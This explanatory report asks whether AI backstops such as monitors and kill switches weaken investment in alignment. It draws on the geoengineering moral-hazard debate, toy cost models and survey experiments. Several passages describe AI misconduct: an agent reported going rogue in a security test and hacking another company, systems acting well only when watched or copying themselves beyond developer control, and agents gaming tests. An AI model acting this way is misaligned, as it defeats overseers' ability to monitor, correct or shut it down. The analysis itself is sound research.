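# Do AI safety backstops weaken investment in alignment?

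## What AI backstops are and why they are compared with geoengineering

Alignment work is the research and training that developers do so that an AI system's aims and conduct match what they and its users intend. A backstop is a measure that limits harm if alignment fails, such as monitoring the system, keeping the power to shut it down, or standing ready to step in during an emergency. Most people who worry about advanced AI want both, but some of them also fear that the two compete, because a developer, funder or government that trusts the backstop may put less into alignment. Climate researchers have argued for more than twenty years over whether solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight away from it, might similarly weaken the will to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Much of the vocabulary and a good part of the evidence used to discuss AI backstops come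 from that argument.

### Monitoring, shutdown and emergency intervention

In a factory, sound wiring makes a fire less likely, just as alignment work makes misconduct by an AI system less likely. Monitoring is like the smoke alarm, and a shutdown power is like the switch that stops every machine. An emergency intervention is like the fire brigade, which has equipment and authority that the owner lacks.

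Monitoring an AI system can be as simple as having a second program read each command from a coding agent (an AI system that carries out programming tasks by itself) and hold the strange ones until a person has reviewed them. To shut down a model that it runs on its own servers, a company may only need to cut the power or the network connection, according to Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation quoted in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026). Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested building the control into every data-centre chip, so that the chip stops unless it receives a message from the authorities each minute.

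On 23 July 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system able to cause catastrophic harm. The trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend, as Rozen (2026) reported in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*. Days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI had announced that one of its agents went rogue in a security test and set off a hack that compromised the infrastructure of another AI company,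 Hugging Face. In late November Lieu, by then the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass the shutdown powers before its session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

A backstop stops only some alignment failures, and its catch rate, written q, is the share it stops before they do serious harm. Residual risk is the chance of serious harm that remains after both alignment work and the backstop. If a system has a one-in-ten chance of failing dangerously and q is 0.9, the residual risk is one in a hundred. For a kill switch, q is hard even to guess. Vermeer thinks a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial" and a worldwide one close to impossible. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, adds that lawmakers have left it unclear who would pull the switch, what it would turn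 off and when that would be justified.

### Solar geoengineering and the old complaint about quick fixes

The best-studied form of solar geoengineering is spraying tiny reflective particles into the stratosphere, according to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025). Nobody has deployed it, but volcanoes do something similar. Scientists credit the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo with cooling the planet by about half a degree Celsius over two years, according to Environmental News Network's *How Cooling the Planet with Geoengineering Would Upend Climate Economics* (2026). The Royal Society estimates that keeping the Earth one degree cooler would require injecting roughly as much sulphur dioxide every year as Pinatubo released. A scientist quoted in Sky News' *Reflecting sunlight into space could 'buy time' against global warming* (2025) put the cost in the low tens of billions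 of dollars a year, which is cheap by the standards of climate policy. But the greenhouse gases would stay in the air, the oceans would keep acidifying, and rainfall in some regions might get worse. The particles fall out within a year or so while carbon dioxide lingers for centuries, so the spraying might have to continue for a hundred years or more. If it stopped suddenly, the warming it had masked would return quickly.

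The worry is that people will hear that geoengineering is "fast and cheap" and overlook its limitations. Lin (2013), in *Does Geoengineering Present a Moral Hazard?*, describes what might follow if the public mistook geoengineering for full insurance against climate change. Individuals would drop voluntary efforts to cut their emissions, money would shift to schemes that may never work, and support for climate policy would fall. Past arguments for geoengineering give this worry some basis. Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the US House, argued for it in 2008 while Congress was fighting over a climate bill. Wagner (2021) recalls the episode in *Geoengineering*, but adds that this is just what one would expect Gingrich to say.

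The complaint that technological fixes weaken efforts to address the underlying problem is older than geoengineering. *Green Moral Hazards* (Wagner and Zizzamia, 2021) traces it through American environmental history back to the years after the Second World War. In 1966 the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, who coined the term "technological fix", proposed using reactors to desalinate seawater so that people would not have to be persuaded to use less water. He expected a "social engineer" to call such a plan shortsighted and even immoral, and he partly agreed, because fixes tend to be incomplete, replace one problem with another, and at best buy time. The biologists Rachel Carson and Barry Commoner, writing with nuclear fallout in mind, made the scientific case for distrusting large technical schemes. Stewart Brand, editor of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, took the opposite side within the environmental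 movement and later became an early advocate of research on solar geoengineering. The phrase "moral hazard" entered the geoengineering debate only in 2000, in a review by the researcher David Keith.

Wagner and Zizzamia find two objections mixed together in this history. The first is that a quick fix will draw limited money and political will away from the real work. The second is to anything that leaves the existing social order in place. Evidence about effort is relevant to the first objection but barely to the second, and anyone judging an AI backstop will encounter both. For example, a critic who thinks nobody should be building powerful AI has reason to dislike a kill switch even if it takes no time away from alignment work.

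Adaptation to climate change, such as building sea walls, once drew the same charge. Al Gore called it "a kind of laziness" in 1992. Adaptation is now an ordinary part of climate policy, and Wagner and Merk, in *The Hazard of Environmental Morality* (2018), treat this change as a warning against such taboos. Lin argues more cautiously that the episode cannot show whether talk of adaptation would have done damage, because policymakers kept adaptation off the agenda through the 1990s and efforts to cut emissions stalled anyway.

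### Moral hazard, crowding out and the reverse

In insurance, moral hazard involves one party who bears the cost of a loss and another who controls how much care goes into preventing it. Lin's example is a shopkeeper with theft insurance who leaves the door unlocked while he steps into the back office. The term dates from the nineteenth century. Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues (2021) recount in *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback* that some insurers used it to mean arson by the policyholder and others mere carelessness, until economists narrowed it to changes in the insured party's behaviour that the insurance causes and the insurer cannot see. According to Lin, the prediction that insurance reduces care holds only if the insured person responds rationally to incentives, controls the level of care, and regards the payout as making good the loss.

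Wagner and Merk (2019), in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, call "moral hazard" a misnomer for the worry that geoengineering will weaken efforts to cut emissions. There is no separate insurer, since the same societies would emit the gases and spray the particles. The problem is therefore closer to weak self-control, and the plain name for it is crowding out, which means that one kind of effort falls because another has become available. They also think the label does some harm because it makes any trade-off look like a moral failing, when some trade-off is sensible. A person who exercises the right amount and then starts taking statins, which lower the risk of heart disease, might reasonably exercise a little less. Writers on climate have a more specific term, mitigation deterrence, for reducing or delaying emission cuts because a later remedy is expected.

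Wagner and Zizzamia accept the correction but add that when a government supplies or advertises the fix, one party is again shielding another, so the insurance sense of moral hazard applies again. This matters more for AI than for the climate because both cases are likely. A developer that buys good monitoring and then trims its alignment team is crowding out its own work, while one that trims the team because Homeland Security can step in, or because strangers would bear most of the damage, is a case of moral hazard in the proper sense. The remedies differ because making a developer pay for failures makes it bear the cost of its own decisions, but does little for a firm that has honestly overrated its own monitor.

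A backstop can also increase efforts to address the underlying problem. Wagner and Merk point out that a first prescription for statins might prompt a patient to diet. In climate policy, researchers call this effect reverse moral hazard. People learn that serious scientists are considering something as drastic as dimming the sun, conclude that the danger must be grave, and do more about its cause. Corner and Pidgeon (2014), in *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the 'moral hazard' argument*, describe British focus groups in which some participants reacted this way. However, *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect*, an experiment with about 340,000 Facebook users, found little sign of an effect in either direction. Lin doubts the idea because the prospect of flooded coastlines never led people to rush to cut emissions. A kill switch bill could plausibly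 alarm people into doing more, especially if it arrives days after an agent has escaped its test, but it could equally persuade them that the government has the problem under control.

### Where the comparison holds

Emission cuts correspond to alignment work. Both address the cause of the problem, and both are slow and expensive. Much of the benefit goes to people other than those who pay, which makes both easy to put off.

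AI backstops are compared with geoengineering because both can reduce harm sooner than fixing the underlying problem would. The power to shut down a model does not change the model's aims, just as putting particles in the stratosphere does not remove carbon dioxide. Both also prevent only part of the harm, which for a backstop means that its catch rate, q, is below one. The danger to alignment effort comes from overestimating this coverage. A developer that thinks q is 0.99 when it is 0.6 will cut alignment work too far, just as a public that mistakes geoengineering for a full solution will do too little to cut emissions.

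Both kinds of backstop can also hide the underlying problem. Solar geoengineering would keep temperatures down while greenhouse gases kept building up. Similarly, an AI company whose filters quietly block bad actions may see few incidents and conclude that its models are sound, while the misalignment persists from one model to the next or grows. The AI case is worse in one respect, because there is no known way to measure undetected misalignment, whereas measuring carbon dioxide in the air would show how much warming was being masked.

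### Where it breaks

Engineers already know how to cut emissions, for example by building wind farms and closing coal plants, and a given amount of money buys a roughly predictable result. Alignment, by contrast, is an unsolved research problem. AI control is the field that designs backstops against models that may be working against their developers. *The Case Against AI Control Research* argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would very probably kill or permanently disempower humanity unless researchers first solve certain technical alignment problems. If that is right, moving researchers off alignment could delay a discovery on which humanity's future depends, which would be a worse loss than some extra carbon emissions. But the fact that alignment is unsolved also strengthens the case for buying time, because researchers can use that time to look for a solution,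 while postponing a coal plant's closure has no comparable benefit.

The decision-makers also differ. Climate policy depends on whole electorates, whereas a handful of companies, with a few funders and agencies around them, make most of the decisions about alignment work. A survey of the public therefore provides little direct evidence about them. These companies also have a motive that polluters mostly lack. A commenter on *I think alignment work is more promising than control work* notes that AI firms already seem willing to improve the alignment of their models over the medium term, partly for competitive reasons, and a backstop would not remove that motive. However, alignment and backstops draw on the same small pool of specialists. *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* urges many of them to move to backstop research, and guesses that its readers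 should be split about evenly between the two fields. This would directly crowd out alignment research, but the post recommends it on the expectation that the extra backstop research would reduce risk by more than the lost alignment research would have.

Monitoring AI models can help alignment research, whereas cooling the planet with sulphate doesn't help anyone learn to run a steel mill without coal. If a monitor records a model deceiving its user, researchers can look for the training that produced the behaviour and test whether a change removes it. This benefit depends on whether the records reach the alignment team, and an off switch alone provides far less information. Backstops therefore differ in how much they hide the underlying problem, and a monitor with good records may hide very little of it.

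The last difference, which has the opposite effect, is that a misaligned AI system may resist its backstop, whereas particles have no aims. The system could behave well whenever it detects a monitor, or copy itself to machines outside its developer's control, where unplugging the cable would not stop it. The catch rate therefore depends partly on alignment. A developer that neglects alignment work raises the chance of failure and may also lower the share of failures that its backstop can stop.

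The incentive to use a backstop is another weak point. Wagner and Zizzamia note that solar geoengineering may be so cheap that countries deploy too much of it too soon. Vermeer told Hall that companies have the opposite incentive with a kill switch, because shutting down a product costs them business. A kill switch that nobody is willing to use could still be a reason to spend less on alignment.

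### Four questions for judging a backstop

In the geoengineering debate, Corner and Pidgeon distinguish between individuals who relax their efforts, people who expect others to relax, and governments that move money elsewhere. A critic in Issues in Science and Technology's *Solar Climate Intervention* complains that Daniel Bodansky and Andy Parker, two defenders of geoengineering research, focused on individuals and neglected politics in their review of the evidence. In AI, the groups that might cut effort are developers, funders, governments and researchers. A shutdown law might lead a legislature to drop a research grant even if it didn't change a laboratory's budget.

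If AI companies cut alignment work, they will probably keep the work that makes a chatbot follow instructions, because it helps sell the chatbot. Research on systems that do not exist yet has no customer, and a company that feels safe can drop it without anyone outside noticing.

To measure how much a backstop reduces other efforts, we would have to know what people would have done without it, which nobody observes. Wagner and Merk's statin analogy is useful again here, since most patients weren't exercising in the first place. Similarly, if a developer was already doing little alignment work, a backstop can't reduce that work by much. The more important question is then whether the backstop gives the developer another excuse never to start.

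Jebari and colleagues argue that proof of some deterrence does not settle whether to go ahead, because the decision should depend on the net effect and policymakers can add other measures that reduce the deterrence. For example, two backstops might each lead a laboratory to cut its alignment research by a tenth. If one stops most failures and the other stops almost none, only the first is likely to provide enough protection to outweigh the cut.

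## Working out when a backstop lowers alignment effort and when that does harm

Whether a backstop reduces risk overall depends on how much alignment work the developer drops in response and how much risk that work was removing. A toy model with one developer and one decision shows how these two factors combine to determine the result. All its figures are illustrative because nobody has measured how much a unit of alignment work reduces risk.

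### One developer, one decision

The developer buys an amount a of alignment work at a cost of 1 per unit. The chance that its system has an alignment failure is then e^(−a), where e is the constant 2.718, so each full unit of work removes about 63% of whatever chance is left. A backstop catches a share q of the failures, and an uncaught failure costs the developer 100. (If a unit is ten million dollars, an uncaught failure costs a billion.) The developer wants the smallest possible total of what it spends and what it expects to lose:

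a + (1 − q) × 100 × e^(−a)

To find the best a, compare the cost of a little more work with what it saves. The curve e^(−a) falls at a rate equal to its own height, so a little more work reduces the expected loss at a rate of (1 − q) × 100 × e^(−a) per unit. It costs 1 per unit. The developer keeps buying while the saving is larger than the cost, and stops when they are equal:

(1 − q) × 100 × e^(−a) = 1

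Dividing gives e^(−a) = 1 / (100 × (1 − q)). Taking the natural logarithm, which undoes the power of e, gives a = ln(100 × (1 − q)).

With no backstop, q is 0 and a is ln 100, or 4.61. The failure chance is 1%, and so is the residual risk, because nothing catches the failures. With q = 0.9, a falls to ln 10, or 2.30. The failure chance rises to 10%, but the backstop stops nine in ten failures, so the residual risk is still 1%. The backstop has cut the developer's total cost, including its expected loss, from 5.61 to 3.30 without improving safety.

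The same thing happens at other catch rates. The left side of the stopping rule is the developer's expected loss, so the developer always stops when that loss falls to 1, which means a residual risk of 1%. A better backstop lets the developer reach that point with less alignment work. At q = 0.99 the developer does no alignment work and every system fails, but the residual risk is still 1%. Only a backstop better than that reduces the risk, because the developer has no alignment work left to drop. If the developer had kept its effort at 4.61 after installing the 0.9 backstop, the residual risk would have been 0.1%.

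Economists who study computer security use the same stopping rule. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes the Gordon–Loeb model, in which a firm spends on protection until the expected benefit of spending more equals the cost. For two broad classes of curves, the best amount never exceeds about 37% of the loss the firm would otherwise expect. The same ceiling applies to the toy developer. A backstop with q = 0.9 cuts the loss the developer expects before any alignment work from 100 to 10, so the ceiling falls from about 37 to about 3.7, which is less than the 4.61 the developer spent without the backstop.

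### How quickly alignment work pays off

The complete offset comes from the exponential curve. Suppose instead that the failure chance is 1/(1 + a), so that each further unit of alignment work removes a smaller share of the remaining risk. The same steps give 1 + a = √(100 × (1 − q)). With no backstop, the developer does 9 units of work and the residual risk is 10%. With q = 0.9, it does 2.16 units, the failure chance rises to 31.6%, and the residual risk is 3.2%. The developer cuts its alignment work by more than in the exponential case, but the backstop still makes the system safer.

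The effect on safety depends on whether the work the developer drops would have removed a larger or smaller share of the remaining risk than the work it keeps. On the exponential curve, the shares are equal. On the 1/(1 + a) curve, the last units of effort are the least effective, so dropping them does less damage. But alignment research may need a lot of groundwork before it produces results, in which case the last units are the most effective. If the failure chance is e^(−a²/2), for example, the 0.9 backstop cuts effort from 3.42 to 2.54 and raises the residual risk from 0.29% to 0.39%, even though the developer has judged the backstop correctly and saved money overall.

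There is some reason to expect a curve like 1/(1 + a) for everyday errors such as toxic replies or unqualified legal advice. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) assumes that the chance of an accident falls as a power of the amount of safety training data, in line with the scaling laws measured for language models. On curves of this kind, the more slowly the failure chance falls with effort, the less of the backstop's benefit is lost to reduced effort. A 0.9 backstop brings residual risk down to 22% of its old level if the failure chance is 1/√(1 + a), compared with 32% for 1/(1 + a) and 46% for 1/(1 + a)². However, Tsoy sets aside catastrophic risks, which most backstops are meant to address.

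Such assumptions can determine whether a safety measure appears to help. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it. Weak safety rules for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe, while well-placed standards for both parties can make it safer. Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simplified cost curve and its lack of competition and bargaining among the firms that use the system.

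### Overrated catch rates

The analysis so far assumes the developer knows q, the share of failures the backstop stops. If the developer believes q is 0.9 when it is really 0.5, it does 2.30 units of alignment work on the exponential curve, and failures rise to 10%. The backstop stops only half of them, so residual risk is 5%, five times the 1% it would be with no backstop.

| Illustrative case | Work bought if failure chance is e^(−a) | Residual risk | Work bought if failure chance is 1/(1 + a) | Residual risk |
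|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backstop | 4.61 | 1% | 9.00 | 10% |
| q = 0.9, developer adjusts | 2.30 | 1% | 2.16 | 3.2% |
| Developer believes 0.9, truth is 0.5 | 2.30 | 5% | 2.16 | 15.8% |
| q = 0.9, work unchanged | 4.61 | 0.1% | 9.00 | 1% |

On the exponential curve, any overestimate of the catch rate q leaves the system riskier than it would be with no backstop, and the added risk grows quickly as the believed rate approaches 1. A developer that thinks q is 0.99 when it is 0.6 does no alignment work and ends up with a residual risk of 40%. On the 1/(1 + a) curve, by contrast, a developer that believes q is 0.9 is still safer than with no backstop as long as the true figure is above about 0.68.

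*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this the false sense of security problem. It applies the term to alignment work itself, which can also make people think a system is safer than it is, and recommends outside audits and keeping the ability to reverse a deployment. Underestimating a backstop has the opposite effect. If the developer believes the backstop's effectiveness is 0.5 when it is actually 0.9, it puts in 3.91 units of alignment effort and the residual risk is 0.2%. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on how people respond when something becomes safer, therefore suggests favouring measures that work better than people think. It concedes that improvements can rarely be kept secret, because a laboratory has to know about a technique to use it. A commenter suggests a more practical approach of telling people whenever a project has reduced risk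 by much less than they believe.

### Harm to outsiders

Suppose an uncaught failure does 1,000 of damage in total, of which the developer bears only 100. The developer's choices don't change, but society would want more alignment work: 6.91 units with no backstop and 4.61 with q = 0.9. The developer was already doing 4.61 units before it had the backstop. Dropping to 2.30 saves it 2.30 in spending and adds 0.9 to its own expected loss, so it is better off, but the total expected loss rises by 9.

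Even so, outsiders are no worse off than they were without a backstop, because the residual risk is 1% either way. They are worse off if the backstop protects the developer better than it protects them. For example, a monitor might stop 90% of an agent's attacks on the developer's own servers but only half of its attacks on other people's. A developer considering only its own losses would cut its alignment work to 2.30 units, which would raise the risk to outsiders from 1% to 5% even if nobody had overestimated the monitor.

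A backstop can also change which systems get released. Without one, a system has to be worth more than 5.61 to the developer to cover its alignment costs and expected losses. With q = 0.9, it has to be worth only 3.30. A system worth 5 would therefore stay in the laboratory without the backstop, posing no risk to the public, but be released with it. Once released, it has a 1% chance of doing 1,000 of damage. That is an expected loss of 10, twice what the system is worth to the developer. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley, where a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for society to want it released.

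### Sensible reallocation and harmful cuts

Cutting alignment work is a sensible reallocation if the work was worth less than it cost, counting everyone's losses and how often the backstop actually catches failures. Otherwise the cut is harmful, though the backstop may still be worth having.

Most formal models of solar geoengineering deal with the sensible kind of reduction in effort. They calculate the best policy for society as a whole, so no harm falls outside the decision. *Solar geoengineering, uncertainty, and the price of carbon* (Shayegh and colleagues, 2018) finds that the best policy with geoengineering cuts emissions by up to eight percentage points less and has a carbon price up to 15% lower. More carbon ends up in the air and the oceans, but temperatures are lower than without geoengineering. *An Economic Anatomy of Optimal Climate Policy* (Moreno-Cruz, Wagner and Keith, 2017)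 also finds higher emissions, lower temperatures and higher welfare. In the toy model, these would be partial offsets, closer to the 1/(1 + a) curve than to the exponential one. *Optimal climate policy in 3D* (Belaia, Moreno-Cruz and Keith, 2021) finds that geoengineering makes it best to delay some emission cuts, and describes this as "distinct from moral hazard".

That description is right about the model, but it offers limited reassurance about real governments, because a calculation of the best policy can't show whether they would stop at the best amount. Similarly, an ideal AI developer that counted every loss and knew q could safely cut some alignment work, but this is weak evidence about a company that does neither.

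*Defusing the mitigation obstruction argument against geoengineering and carbon dioxide removal*, which draws on earlier reviews by Morrow and Halstead, distinguishes three possibilities. Reduced emission cuts might be justified, bad but outweighed by the good that geoengineering does, or bad enough to outweigh that good. The toy developer on the 1/(1 + a) curve is an example of the second if most of the damage falls on outsiders. It cuts alignment work too far, leaving a residual risk of 3.2% when 1% was available, but the risk would have been 10% without the backstop. Banning the backstop would therefore make things worse, and it would be better to keep the alignment work going.

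### Spending the safety on capability

The developer in the toy model can only change how much alignment work it does. A real developer can also build a more capable system or release it more widely. *Notes on risk compensation* calls this response risk compensation and distinguishes it from crowding out. In its model, a laboratory takes the amount of safety work, S, as given and chooses a level of capability, C. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S). The laboratory gets C + k if it avoids catastrophe and nothing if it doesn't, where k is how much more it values life without AI than a catastrophe.

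The laboratory's best choice of capability is C = S − k, where S is the amount of safety work. If k is 0, doubling the safety work makes the laboratory double the capability, so the chance of survival stays at 37% whatever S is. If k is positive, more safety work lowers the chance of survival. With k = 1, for instance, raising S from 2 to 10 lowers it from 61% to 41%. At S = 1 this laboratory would build nothing dangerous. Similarly, if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, few people would fly and so few would die in crashes.

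These results depend on the laboratory always being able to gain from more capability. If C can't go above 1 and k is 0, raising S from 1 to 10 lifts the chance of survival from 37% to 90%, because the laboratory can't trade the extra safety for more capability. The essay uses this to explain why safety features seem to change behaviour more in motor racing than in commercial flying, where there is very little to gain from recklessness. A commenter argues that AI companies are hardly holding back for safety now. If so, a safety measure has little restraint to relax. The author partly agrees but thinks this may well change as systems become more dangerous.

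Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model, built with Robert Trager, that has the same condition. In the model, safety improvements always reduce risk when companies are already at the limit of performance, but may be wasted when companies are well below it, especially if they have rivals. The announcement describes an outright rise in risk as very unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions. *Notes on risk compensation* takes the possibility more seriously, though it also predicts only partial compensation in most cases.

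An AI agent could respond to a safeguard too. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models agents that divide computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. Firms can pay for verification that makes the unauthorised task less attractive. When all firms do this, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly restores the agents' incentive to pursue the unauthorised task. More verification therefore doesn't necessarily raise human welfare, but a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can. This suggests that the source of a backstop's funding may matter as much as the amount.

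### Backstops that encourage alignment work

Insurance economists have long known that some safeguards complement each other. *Prevention and Precaution*, by Courbage, Peter and colleagues, distinguishes self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, from self-insurance, which makes it less severe. Alignment work is self-protection, while a backstop is closer to self-insurance because the failure still happens but does less damage. Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker showed in 1972 that buying insurance reduces self-insurance but can increase self-protection, as Courbage (2001) recounts in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*. According to Healthcare Economist, the reason is the premium. If the insurer can see how careful customers are and charges careful ones less, they have a reason to take more care. If it can't, they take less. The toy developer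 faces no penalty for relying on its backstop, so it is like a policyholder whom the insurer can't observe.

Briys, Schlesinger and Schulenburg (1991), in *Reliability of Risk Management*, show that even insurance and self-insurance may stop being substitutes if a safeguard might not work. This would not affect the toy developer, which cares only about averages and so treats a q of 0.9 the same as an even chance of 0.8 or 1. A more cautious company might treat them differently.

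A backstop may also make alignment work more productive. For example, a monitor that keeps good records might do this. Suppose the 0.9 backstop doubles the effect of each unit of alignment work, so that the failure chance becomes e^(−2a). The developer then buys only 1.50 units, less than with an ordinary backstop, but the residual risk falls to 0.5%. Someone who looked only at the size of the alignment budget would wrongly conclude that this backstop had done harm.

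Such a backstop can lead a developer to start alignment work that would be almost useless without it. If a unit of work costs 1 and reduces the expected loss by only 0.5, the developer buys none and every system fails. If a monitor then catches half the failures and makes the work ten times as effective, the developer buys about 18 units, the failure chance falls to 40% and the residual risk falls to 20%. But tenfold is a large gain to expect from a monitor. With a smaller gain, the monitor's own protection could still leave the developer with no reason to start.

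In climate models, reliance on a backstop can raise the value of fixing the cause. *The Geoengineering Put* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) compares geoengineering to a put option, a contract that limits an investor's losses. In its baseline, the prospect of future geoengineering lowers today's best carbon tax by about 3.4% and raises the value of fossil-fuel firms by 6.5%. If the cooling is certain to continue, it also discourages research on removing carbon from the air, because lower carbon prices mean smaller rewards for inventors. But if the cooling might stop, carbon removal becomes more valuable as masked warming builds up, because removal reduces the harm from a sudden halt.

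In the baseline, geoengineering holds carbon-removal research below its normal level until carbon dioxide reaches 706 parts per million, compared with about 427 today. Welfare is still higher with geoengineering than without it, unless geoengineering is very likely to be halted and a halt would do serious damage even at moderate carbon levels. A developer with a growing stock of masked misalignment could in principle also increase its alignment research as the stock grew, but only if it knew how large the stock was.

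### Developers that are not optimising

All these models assume that the decision-maker has already chosen the best amount of effort. Joseph Aldy, a Harvard policy scholar writing in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that climate policy has never been near that amount, so there is little reason to expect governments to cut their efforts when geoengineering arrives. The toy model supports this argument up to a point. A developer that does only 1 unit of alignment work, out of habit or inattention, has a residual risk of 37%. A 0.9 backstop lowers this to 3.7%, but the developer still has no reason to do less work, because the best amount is now 2.30 units. Aldy also notes that safeguards displace one another all the time without anyone objecting. Solar panels, for example, reduce the benefit of insulating a house.

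Other developers may have a fixed allowance for safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of a system's usefulness for safety and tries to get the most safety for what it gives up, though it notes that real developers don't always choose this way. Under a fixed allowance, whatever goes to a backstop comes directly out of alignment work. If the allowance is 4.61 and a backstop that catches 90% of failures uses 1, alignment work drops to 3.61 on the exponential curve, and the residual risk falls from 1% to 0.27%. The backstop reduces risk as long as it uses less than 2.30, the amount of alignment work that would cut risk by the same factor. A backstop that catches only half the failures would have to use less than 0.69.

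## Measuring how people respond to news of a backstop

The developer in the toy model cuts its alignment work because that lowers its costs. Researchers have to run experiments to find out whether real people put in less effort when they hear about a backstop. The most useful experiments so far concern solar geoengineering.

Asking people how they would respond to a backstop is not enough, because a guess about how one would react is weaker evidence than the reaction itself. In the summer of 2013, Corner and Pidgeon asked 610 people in the UK, among other things, whether geoengineering would weaken their own efforts against climate change. People who doubted climate change were more likely to agree that it would reduce their own motivation, but they may have had little motivation to lose.

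### Random assignment, control texts and outcomes

In a survey experiment, researchers split participants at random, give one group a text about the backstop, and then ask everyone the same questions or give them the same choices. With enough people, the groups start out nearly alike in age, politics and concern about the problem. The group without the text therefore serves as a baseline, and any difference between the groups' average answers comes from the text or from chance.

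What the control group reads matters a good deal. In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) gave about half of their participants a summary and illustration of solar geoengineering and gave the rest nothing. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the information from the effect of reading more. If the first group had become more supportive of cutting emissions, the cause might have been the few extra minutes they spent thinking about the climate.

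*Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) used two control groups. One read about climate change and ordinary ways of cutting emissions, and the other read about racism. Everyone also read about abortion and CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, to keep participants from guessing that the researchers cared only about the climate. People who guess a study's purpose may give the answers they think the researchers want.

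The last choice is whether to measure what people say or what they do, since people can say they support a carbon tax without giving up any money. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo compared five earlier experiments and found that none combined a hidden purpose, a control text about the climate and a measure of real behaviour.

### How many people an experiment needs

Even two groups that read the same text will give slightly different average answers by chance. The size of this difference depends on the number of people and on the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. With n people in each group, the typical chance difference, called the standard error, is √(2/n) standard deviations.

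By convention, researchers count a difference as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because luck alone produces one that large only 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of clearing that bar, an experiment needs a true effect 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.8 in all. Setting the effect d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives:

n = 2 × (2.8 / d)²

To detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, the experiment needs about 1,600 people per group. On the five-point scale that Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo used to measure support for a carbon tax, an effect of that size is about 0.14 of a point, which is how much the average would fall if one reader in seven moved down one point. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. With 200 people per group, an experiment can reliably detect only effects of at least 0.28 standard deviations.

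Small experiments can miss small effects. *In search of weakened resolve* (Austin and Converse, 2021) reports eight experiments with 2,514 people, using realistic descriptions of solar geoengineering and carbon removal. It found no compelling evidence of strong or reliable effects on people's commitment to cutting emissions. The experiments averaged about 314 people each. If each compared two equal groups, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 standard deviations or more, although all eight together could detect a difference of about 0.11. *Geoengineering and Licensing* (Austin, 2020) reports seven experiments with 1,985 people and a similar lack of effect on feelings of urgency and on motivation to behave in environmentally friendly ways. The two series probably overlap, so they should not be counted as fifteen independent failures to find crowding out.

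Researchers who report no significant effect may still have missed one. The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured difference, shows roughly how large that effect could be, because effects outside it fit the data badly.

### Support for taxes and emission cuts

*Geoengineering, moral hazard, and trust in climate science* (Fairbrother, 2016) reports an experiment that gave a nationally representative British sample a brief introduction to solar geoengineering. The introduction had no effect on most people's willingness to pay taxes on polluting energy. It increased trust in climate science among political conservatives who were asked about taxes first, the opposite of what one would expect if the idea of a technological fix made people complacent.

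In June 2020, Cherry and colleagues asked 1,571 American adults whether they would vote for a national carbon tax, a question closer to a real decision than whether they support climate policy in general. The tax was modelled on a 2018 referendum in Washington state. It would start at $15 per ton of carbon dioxide and cost the average person about $10 a month. Of those who had read about geoengineering, 68.7% said they would vote for the tax, compared with 65.5% of those who had read nothing about it. The difference of 3.2 percentage points has a p-value of 0.172, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

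After adjusting for participants' characteristics and opinions, Cherry and colleagues found a difference of 3.5 points (p = 0.040) and concluded that news of geoengineering raises support for the tax. The adjustment is questionable because it included two opinions that the researchers asked about after the vote, namely how well participants thought the tax would work and how much it would hurt their local economy. If the news had changed those opinions, adjusting for them could have hidden part of its effect or created a false one. The raw comparison is safer, and it suggests only that a large fall in support is unlikely.

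The people who reacted were mostly those who already favoured the tax, which the average does not show. Support rose from 79.8% to 86.1% among people with egalitarian views, and from 79.4% to 85.6% among those who put the community ahead of self-reliance. It hardly moved among people with hierarchical or individualist views.

A survey experiment from April 2024 avoided the problem with adjustments by asking 2,509 US residents about their politics and their concern about global warming before showing them anything about remedies. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to read about cutting emissions, spraying particles into the stratosphere, both or neither. They measured average support for eight policies, including a carbon tax, stricter fuel standards and subsidies for renewable energy.

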